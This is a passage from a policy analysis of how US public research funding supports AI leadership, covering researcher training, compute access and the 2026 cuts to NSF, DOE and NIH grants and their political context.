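If a dollar of research produces $4 of benefits and Americans get $2 of them, the dollar was well spent. The other $2 goes to many countries, so no single rival gets as much as the United States. But a poorer rival may still grow faster in percentage terms and narrow the gap. A rival in AI might also get more than its share, since it can read the papers and download the code the day they come out.

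The results are more encouraging for the adoption of norms. De Souza and colleagues think the gains probably spread through open science and through imports such as machinery, software and medicines. Poorer countries may also find it easier to adopt a new technology because they have less old equipment to replace. Technical norms can spread in the same ways, but their adoption doesn't bring control over them. De Souza and colleagues also warn that tariffs, export controls and limits on migration could slow adoption.

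The most direct evidence about leadership comes from the US military's funding of university research, which political pressure led to being cut around 1970. It fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Gross's *Retreating from Science* finds that universities then had fewer scientists, produced fewer PhDs and published less. The American lead shrank in the fields that had depended on military money. This supports the claim that public research can sustain a lead, but leaves open whether the same is true of AI, where companies now do much of the research that universities and the state once did.

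### Training people and keeping them

Campbell and colleagues estimate that about 54% of federal spending on nondefence research pays for people. Part of that money employs researchers for as long as the funding lasts, and part trains new ones. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that a 1% increase in government research capital raised the number of working researchers by up to 0.5% for a few years. It also raised the number of new doctorates in science and engineering by more than 1%, but only after about ten years.

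The Budget Office values that training partly because people with doctorates invent more. In a 2003 American survey, about 19% of researchers with a doctorate had been named on a patent application in the previous five years, compared with 7% of those with only a bachelor's degree. The Office assumes that a new researcher contributes to productivity for 25 years, so a grant that trains people can keep raising productivity long after it ends.

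Whether a country benefits from the researchers it trains depends on where they live afterwards. Foreigners make up around 42% of doctoral students in science and engineering at American universities. Most of those who earn AI doctorates there have stayed, which gives the United States researchers whose earlier schooling other countries paid for. Tri Dao, who came to Stanford from Vietnam, now teaches at Princeton and helps run an American AI company.

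Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where the US Navy and NSF helped fund his research on language models, and then returned to China. One founder like him can matter more than hundreds of average graduates, so it is hard to judge from the numbers alone how well the United States is doing. Turning foreign students away would be a poor remedy, because the United States would also lose those who would have stayed.

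Many researchers leave universities for companies. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Public research produces some of its benefits this way, as when Ian Buck took his ideas about GPU programming to Nvidia. But the departures become a problem if too few researchers remain to publish and to teach students. Gross found that after cuts to military research funding in the 1970s, young scientists who had relied on that money were more likely than their peers to leave universities. Some of them then patented more, but science-based innovation in the related technologies seems to have fallen overall.

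Researchers leave public institutions partly for better pay and partly for more computing power. The National AI Research Resource is meant to help with the second problem. NSF began a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and a group of companies. Researchers and teachers propose projects, and reviewers award them time on a government supercomputer or a company's cloud, or access to data and models. Nvidia promised $30 million of technology and support, and Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits. The pilot has supported several hundred projects.

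A federal task force had proposed something much larger in 2023, at $2.6 billion over six years. If all of that money were spent renting chips at $2 an hour, it would keep about 25,000 running for six years, roughly the capacity of Oak Ridge's new Lux machine. Thousands of researchers would have to share them, which rules out training frontier models, but a team with eight GPUs for a month could do the kind of work that produced FlashAttention. For a state that wants new methods more than its own equivalent of ChatGPT, many small allocations are probably the better use of the money.

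There is little evidence yet on how many researchers stay in universities because of such access. A free allocation also doesn't close the salary gap, and a researcher who wants to study how the largest models behave may still have to join a company.

### Whether AI changes the returns

All these estimates come from a time when people did nearly all the thinking. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), at Los Alamos, expect this to change. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* discusses problems that need several kinds of expert but have solutions that are easy to check, such as finding a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some codes.

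They imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together come up with one promising idea a year, at a cost of about a million dollars. AI agents, they say, could generate and test a thousand algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the agents would produce promising ideas at a lower cost even if each attempt were three million times less likely to succeed. They conclude that advantage "may hinge less on scarce, highly trained human labor" and more on computing power and the energy to run it.

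The arithmetic overstates AI's advantage, because attempts by the same model are not independent. If a model lacks a crucial fact or keeps making the same mistake, its thousandth attempt may add little to its first. Somebody also has to choose the problem and write the test. The authors work for a laboratory that wants more computers, and they admit that a fair treatment of the subject is beyond their expertise. But their argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If an attempt is thousands of times cheaper and checking it costs almost nothing, a country with more chips can search much further. For such problems, the money once spent on training a mathematician might well produce more if spent on computing, and the companies have most of the computers.

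In most of science, checking an idea often means building something or waiting for an experiment. If AI makes ideas much easier to produce but not much easier to test, testing will probably become the bottleneck.

Suppose an X-ray facility can test 200 materials a year, and AI increases the number of candidates from 300 to 3,000. The facility still tests 200, so scientists gain only if AI helps them choose better ones. A second instrument would double the number of tests. The extra candidates would raise the return on DOE's X-ray sources, reactors and automated laboratories, which companies are less likely to build for themselves.

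If AI takes over the reading, programming and routine analysis that doctoral students do, professors may hire fewer of them, and the state would get less of the long-lasting benefit that the Budget Office attributes to doctorates. But if experiments become what limits research, people who can run them and tell when a result is wrong should become more valuable, and much of that skill is still learned through years of work in a laboratory.

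## Research funding cuts and the strategy

The Trump administration wants the United States to lead in science that uses AI, yet for two years running it has asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected the first request and has not yet decided on the second. NSF still made far fewer grants than usual in 2026, because the administration has a good deal of power over money Congress has already provided.

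### What Congress provided and what agencies spent

The president requests a sum for each agency and Congress appropriates what it chooses. The agency then obligates the money, which means committing it to particular grants and contracts. People on both sides often cite a requested cut as if Congress had already approved it. US fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

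| Billions of dollars | 2026 request | 2026 appropriation | 2026 obligations | 2027 request | 2027 House draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 | 6.4 (research funds) | 3.96 | 7.0 |
| DOE Office of Science | 7.09 | 8.40 | – | 7.14 | 8.53 |
| NIST | About 0.8 | 1.85 | – | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| NIH | 27.9 | 47.2 | About 34 (outside researchers) | 41.2 | 47.3 |

The appropriations and the 2027 figures come from Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). Most of the 2026 requests come from *Federal Research Cuts Threaten U.S. Innovation and Leadership* by the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents about 70 leading research universities. Two cells are blank because the public trackers count grants, while the Office of Science and NIST spend most of their money on laboratories and their own staff.

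Congress had not passed a 2027 budget by early December. A temporary law keeps agencies' funding at 2026 levels until 11 December. The House draft would cut NSF's budget by 20%, while the Senate's would raise it slightly (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

Estimates of the NSF cut differ because they use different baselines. Science Societies' *Research funding holds steady* uses the $9.06 billion that Congress provided for 2025. AAU uses $8.826 billion, which excludes $234 million that Congress had labelled emergency spending and the White House budget office (OMB) did not release. For 2026 Congress provided $8.75 billion. The 2027 request would cut NSF's budget by 56% from the $9.06 billion figure and by 55% from either of the other two. For the Office of Science, the requested cut is 13% from the 2025 budget or 15% from the slightly larger 2026 one.

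The budget request would cut NIST's main research account by 42%, from $1.25 billion to $729 million, compared with a 54% cut to its total funding. A research cut that large is still odd if the aim is to influence technical norms, even though officials wanted more money for CAISI in the same budget.

AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) reports that NSF obligated $6.4 billion in research funds in 2026, down 23% from $8.3 billion the year before. It uses data from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants. Congress had provided about $8.1 billion for NSF's research and education accounts, so about $1.7 billion seems to have gone unobligated. OMB had predicted that amount in August, but the New York Times put the sum NSF withheld at $1.4 billion.

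An NSF spokesperson said the agency had kept the money for "agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives". *Nature* reported that about $1 billion of it was for the Grand Research Challenges, a White House project. The money isn't lost yet, because NSF has two years to spend each appropriation. Zhang (2026) recalls in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* that in June, Republicans on the House Science Committee had called NSF's spending "very commensurate" with previous years, but by the end of September that was plainly wrong.

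NIH started slowly too but spent its whole budget for outside researchers. Noam Ross of Grant Witness thinks the difference between the two agencies shows the importance of the restrictions Congress writes into spending bills.

### Fewer grants

NSF made 10,937 awards in 2024, 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026, a fall of 43% in two years. According to Agarwal's *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (2026), NSF had made 63% fewer grants by early July than its average by that date in 2021 to 2024. The computing directorate, which covers AI, did better than most fields but had still made 43% fewer (474 instead of 838). The social sciences had made 38 instead of 357.

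Researchers also wait longer for funding decisions. At one university that Agarwal cites, the proposals NSF chose to fund had been pending for 395 days on average. A professor who expects a decision within six months can offer a student a place and pay them from other funds for a few months, but few professors can cover more than a year this way.

An agency can also spend its full budget and still start fewer projects. In 2025 NIH awarded $36.58 billion in research grants, but only 17% of applicants succeeded, the lowest share in 30 years, according to AAU. One reason is that NIH paid for many projects several years in advance.

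Suppose an agency has $100 million a year, and each project costs $500,000 a year for five years. If it pays one year at a time, it supports 200 projects and starts 40 new ones each year. The older projects take $80 million, which leaves $20 million for the first year of the new ones. If the agency switches to paying for all five years at the start, a new project costs $2.5 million, so the $20 million funds only eight. As the old commitments run out, the number of new projects rises to 16, 24 and 32, and returns to 40 in the fifth year.

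The drop is therefore temporary, and the agency has more freedom afterwards. But scientists who start their careers in the first few years are worse off.

NSF has also moved money between fields. Its research account was exactly the same size in 2024 and 2026, but the directorate for technology and partnerships (TIP) grew by 46%, to $901 million, according to *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* by Joel Widder (2026), a longtime advocate for NSF. The six older research directorates, including computing, lost a total of $860 million, or 16%. Congress had told NSF not to let any directorate fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six did.

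The shift takes money from colleges and universities, which train researchers and publish their methods. They receive about 80% of NSF's research and education money as a whole, but a law reserves much of TIP's budget for small businesses, which received 41% of it in 2025. The shift is not obviously bad for AI, because TIP helps turn research into products.

### Cancelled grants, an empty board and visas

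The administration began cancelling grants soon after taking office in 2025, saying they did not match its priorities. AAU's *We're in a Race with China* puts the value of the cancelled grants at nearly $4 billion for NIH and about $1 billion for NSF. Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) gives a lower figure for NSF, $762 million in June 2026, but counts only the unspent part of grants that were still cancelled. NSF had by then begun another round of cancellations. Its 2025 cancellations fell mostly on science education and on efforts to bring more kinds of people into science, so the direct loss to AI research was probably small. The indirect loss may be larger, since it is risky to hire people on a grant that the government can cancel halfway through.

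In April 2026 the White House fired the entire National Science Board, which Congress created in 1950 to set NSF's policies. Its seats were still empty in September, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026). Widder partly blames Congress's 2012 decision to stop requiring Senate confirmation for board members, which he thinks made them easier to remove. NSF had also lost about a third of its staff since January 2025 and had been without a permanent director for 16 months.

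Grants can continue while the board is empty, but the vacancies affect who decides what good science is. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), OMB has proposed rules that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which proposals get money. Congress has blocked the rules until 11 December. If they take effect, foreign scientists may reasonably wonder whether an American testing method was funded on scientific or political grounds, which would make the method harder to export.

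Visa rules could matter more for AI than most of the cancelled grants, because so many AI doctoral students come from abroad. In September 2025 the president imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which universities and companies use to hire foreign specialists. By October 2026 a second judge had blocked the fee. The government has also replaced the H-1B lottery with a system that favours highly skilled workers, according to AIP's *The Week of Jan 5, 2026* (2026). This change mainly affects companies, since universities don't have to enter the lottery, and it might help AI firms. AAU also reports that the government has revoked the visas of foreign scholars, which has no such benefit for research.

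### What a 15% cap does to one grant

A research grant pays direct costs, such as a scientist's salary, and indirect costs, which are the project's share of buildings, electricity and administration. Each university negotiates its indirect cost rate with the government, often between 50% and 60% at large research universities. NIH, DOE, NSF and the Defense Department each tried to cap the rate at 15% in 2025.

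A three-year grant to study why AI models make mistakes might have direct costs of $500,000. The calculation excludes $50,000 for a server and $50,000 for a student's tuition, which leaves $400,000.

| | At 55% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Indirect costs (on $400,000) | $220,000 | $60,000 |
| Total grant | $720,000 | $560,000 |

The scientists' budget stays the same, but the university gets $160,000 less, so the grant shrinks by 22%. A university with 200 such grants would lose $32 million over the three years. It would still have to pay to power and cool the server out of the reduced funds, because electricity is an indirect cost.

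Supporters of a cap say the government could spend the savings on more research. If NSF kept this grant at $720,000, the direct budget could rise 28%, to about $639,000. NIH pointed out that private foundations often pay 15% or less. But foundations usually let researchers charge some overheads as direct costs, and universities can accept these low rates partly because the government pays for the buildings. A lower rate might well make universities run their offices more cheaply, but a sudden drop to 15% would mostly make them postpone repairs, turn down grants or, if they have endowments, draw on them.

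AAU and other groups sued, and federal judges blocked all four caps in 2025. An appeals court upheld the ruling against NIH in January 2026. Congress has also forbidden the administration to change the rates on its own, and the temporary budget law continues that ban. So universities have not yet lost the money in the example, although the threat of a cap makes them more cautious about new buildings and jobs.

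### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Some critics of the Genesis Mission say that DOE has relabelled old programmes, and others say it has taken money away from scientists who don't work on AI. The evidence for relabelling is strong. According to Lockwood, the $320 million that DOE announced for Genesis in December 2025 included $79 million for a long-running programme in scientific computing and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment that has operated since the 1980s. Together, these make up about 30% of the total. IFP likewise found that most of the early Genesis funding came from DOE's regular budget and had previously supported existing work. The relabelling neither cut nor increased DIII-D's funding.

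It is harder to establish that Genesis took money from other scientists. Lockwood's "understanding" is that DOE took the $293 million for its March 2026 call from the research budgets of its own programmes, which then had to compete to get it back. Later that month, DOE announced that it would merge its particle physics and nuclear physics programmes. All the physicists interviewed for *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (Cho, 2026) expected their funding to be squeezed to help pay for Genesis. But one of them, Young-Kee Kim, said DOE merged the programmes because it had lost too many staff to run them separately.

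In an interview with Zhang, Gil rejected the reports of diversion. He had earlier told Congress that DOE's new offices would complement its basic research. His denial is easier to accept for 2026 than for the administration's 2027 request, which would have cut the Office of Science by $1.26 billion and given $1.2 billion to a separate office for AI and quantum computing. Within the Office of Science, advanced computing would have lost only 1%, as AIP reported, while biological and environmental research would have lost 54% and basic energy sciences 20%.

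The two sums may match by accident, but physicists would still have good reason to worry. The basic energy sciences program also funds DOE's X-ray sources, so cutting it to pay for more AI would weaken one of the laboratories' main advantages over companies.

Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion office. The Senate draft instead caps spending on Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $468 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

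At other agencies, officials are open about moving money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that federal research funding would fall in 2027, and that the $5 billion promised for AI in science would come out of the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies. Moving money to AI could be sensible, but it does not add $5 billion to American science.

### The case against the cuts

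AAU argues that the cuts would "effectively cede the race to China", where research spending is growing fast. AAU's members have a direct financial interest in this argument, and one of its examples is weak. AAU credits Zhejiang University with producing DeepSeek, but the university only taught the company's founder. The example does support AAU's better point that countries get AI companies partly by training people who might start them.

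The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with ties to the technology industry, also opposes cuts to federal research and believes they would benefit China. ITIF's support is useful to the universities because it has no laboratories that could lose funding.

Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) made a broader criticism, telling Axios that the goal of scientific leadership is hard to reconcile with policy unless the country reverses a "four-decade-long reduction in public spend on R&D". He presumably means spending as a share of the economy, since the dollar amounts have grown. If he's right, the present administration inherited much of the problem. Widder's figures support him. Adjusted for inflation, NSF's 2026 budget is almost exactly what it was in 2006, even though Congress has passed several laws promising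 to double it.

Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, welcomes Genesis but doesn't think it can replace NSF. He told Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, that advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers. Reinforcement learning supports his point, since it began partly as a theory about brain cells. A budget that protects research labeled as AI would not necessarily have protected that work.

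Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist also quoted by Liu, expects the advantage to go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy, whether or not it has the best models. On this view, the most damaging cuts may be those to ordinary training. The House draft provides nothing for NSF's separate education account, which received $938 million in 2026.

Even Gil, who is part of the administration, says that Genesis is "limited by funding", though he hasn't criticised the cuts elsewhere.

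### The administration's case

The administration says it is concentrating on what matters most. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* prioritizes the Genesis platform, AI models for science, training in AI and quantum research. DOE's computing budget is consistent with this. NSF's record is less so, because its computing directorate had lost more than two-fifths of its usual grants by July. AI may have done better than that, since the directorate funds much else. But cuts in other fields could still affect AI, because a student of operating systems or networks in 2026 may well be building AI systems in 2030.

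A second argument for the cuts is that much of the spending was wasteful. Trump's August 2025 order on grants cited a claim that more than a quarter of new NSF grants in 2024 went to diversity and other "far-left" projects. The figure came from Senate Republicans, who counted grants whose descriptions used certain words. Many of those grants were for ordinary science and included a paragraph about reaching more students, which NSF's rules encouraged. Some projects were surely poor value, as in any programme of this size, but cancelling all of them would save far less than a 55% cut.

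Kratsios has a better version of this argument. He told the House committee that there had been a "real decline" in proposals for groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF must be "more deliberative" about what it funds. Many scientists who dislike the cuts would agree that expert panels tend to choose safe projects. TIP's new contracts for large teams, which pay when a team reaches an agreed milestone, could be a useful experiment. Cutting the budget is still a strange remedy, though. Widder calculates that NSF could fund only 7% of proposals under the 2027 request, compared with 19% now. Reviewers would probably become more cautious at that rate, because a single doubtful panel member could sink almost any proposal.

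The administration also expects private money to lead, and companies already do most American research. This argument is strong for building models but weak for basic research, because Bush's point that industry won't pay for enough of it still holds.

The most serious argument for the cuts, which the administration seldom makes explicitly, is that companies rather than universities now develop frontier AI, so a country could cut university research quite deeply and keep its lead in AI for years. The evidence for this is good, at least for the next few years, since the companies' data centres would keep running even if NSF's budget were cut in half.

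But nearly all of the companies' researchers trained at universities, many on public grants. The argument also rests on the assumption that the lead depends on having the best model. A state also needs people who publish its methods if it wants them adopted abroad, and experts who don't work for the companies if it wants independent tests of AI. The cuts harm these two aims more than they harm the country's chances of having the best model.

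### What people have measured so far

The fall in the number of grants is the best-documented effect. The effects on people are more mixed. Scientific American reported that NSF halved its graduate fellowships in April 2025, from the usual 2,000 or so, and later added 500. In 2026 it awarded 2,599, the most ever. Each fellowship pays a student's tuition and $37,000 a year for three years, so the increase counts in the administration's favour. But it doesn't make up for the missing grants, which typically pay for students as well as the staff and equipment they need.

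Some universities have admitted fewer doctoral students. MIT's graduate admissions fell by about 500, or 20%, in 2026, according to College Help Guide, an advice site. MIT blamed federal cuts, a new tax on its endowment and uncertainty about visas, and nobody has separated their effects. A researcher told Liu that the University of North Carolina's computer science department had limited recruitment because it lacked money, but the limit began in 2024, before the cuts.

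The evidence on departures is weaker still. An official at one university told Agarwal that it had lost outstanding faculty to Europe and industry. AAU cites a *Nature* poll in which 75% of scientists were considering leaving the country, but the respondents chose to take part, and many who consider leaving may not leave. Neither source shows how many AI researchers have left, and those who joined an American company are still in the country, although they may publish less.

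Other claims about the cuts are forecasts. AAU cites economists at American University who calculated that halving public research spending would reduce economic output by 7.6%. That isn't absurd as a long-run estimate. If Fieldhouse and Mertens's elasticity of 0.11 held for very large cuts, halving government research capital would lower productivity by

1 − 0.5^0.11 ≈ 7.3%

Research capital shrinks slowly, though. If it loses 16% of its value a year and the government halves its spending, capital would still be at about 59% of its old level after ten years. Productivity would then be about 6% lower, even before allowing for the years that research takes to have an effect. The bigger problem with using this forecast now is that Congress has not halved research spending. Total appropriations for these agencies barely fell in 2026, and the money that NSF held back is a small part of the federal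 research budget.

No forecast of this kind covers leadership in AI. Some of the harm would take years to appear, because a doctorate takes five or six years. A student turned away in 2026 would have started work in about 2032. If each of the 364 computing grants missing by July would have supported two students, about 700 students are affected, although some of them will have found other funding.

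The cuts could reduce the supply of new methods much sooner, because an idea like FlashAttention can spread from a university to the whole industry in a year or two. But nobody can identify the methods that students did not invent, so the country's position in AI will look much the same in 2027 and 2028 whether the critics are right or wrong. It would therefore be premature to cite strong American models in those years as proof that the cuts were harmless, or to blame the cuts if a Chinese model takes the lead next year.

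The cuts appear so far to have weakened the part of the strategy that relies on universities, but to have had little effect on the laboratories' AI work or on the companies. Whether the damage lasts depends mainly on how long the shortage of grants continues. Universities can cover one bad year from reserves. According to Agarwal, some of these are now running out. NSF's plans for 2027 assume another year with over 30% fewer grants in most of the physical sciences.

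### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The outgoing Congress may settle the 2027 budget first, since the temporary funding law expires on 11 December. If it only extends that law, the new Congress will write both the 2027 and 2028 budgets.

A Republican Congress refused to halve NSF's budget, and a Democratic one will almost certainly refuse too. The larger change may be that Congress controls the spending more tightly. It could write a minimum for each NSF directorate into law, whereas the 5% limit for 2026 was only a direction in the accompanying agreement. It could also limit how much money NSF may carry into the next year. According to Harvard, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee, Susan Collins and Patty Murray, have already shown interest in blocking OMB's grant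 rules for all of fiscal 2027.

House Democrats have spent months asking NSF where the missing money went, and they can issue subpoenas starting in January. They can also ask whether NSF will spend the leftover 2026 funds before they expire in September 2027, and whether the Grand Research Challenges will pay for the kind of work Congress intended.

President Trump can still veto spending bills, and Democrats can't override him without Republican votes. OMB will still decide when agencies receive their money. Congress can restore the grants fairly quickly if the president signs a bill that requires it. Rebuilding NSF's staff will take longer, and Congress can't require scientists who moved to Europe to return.
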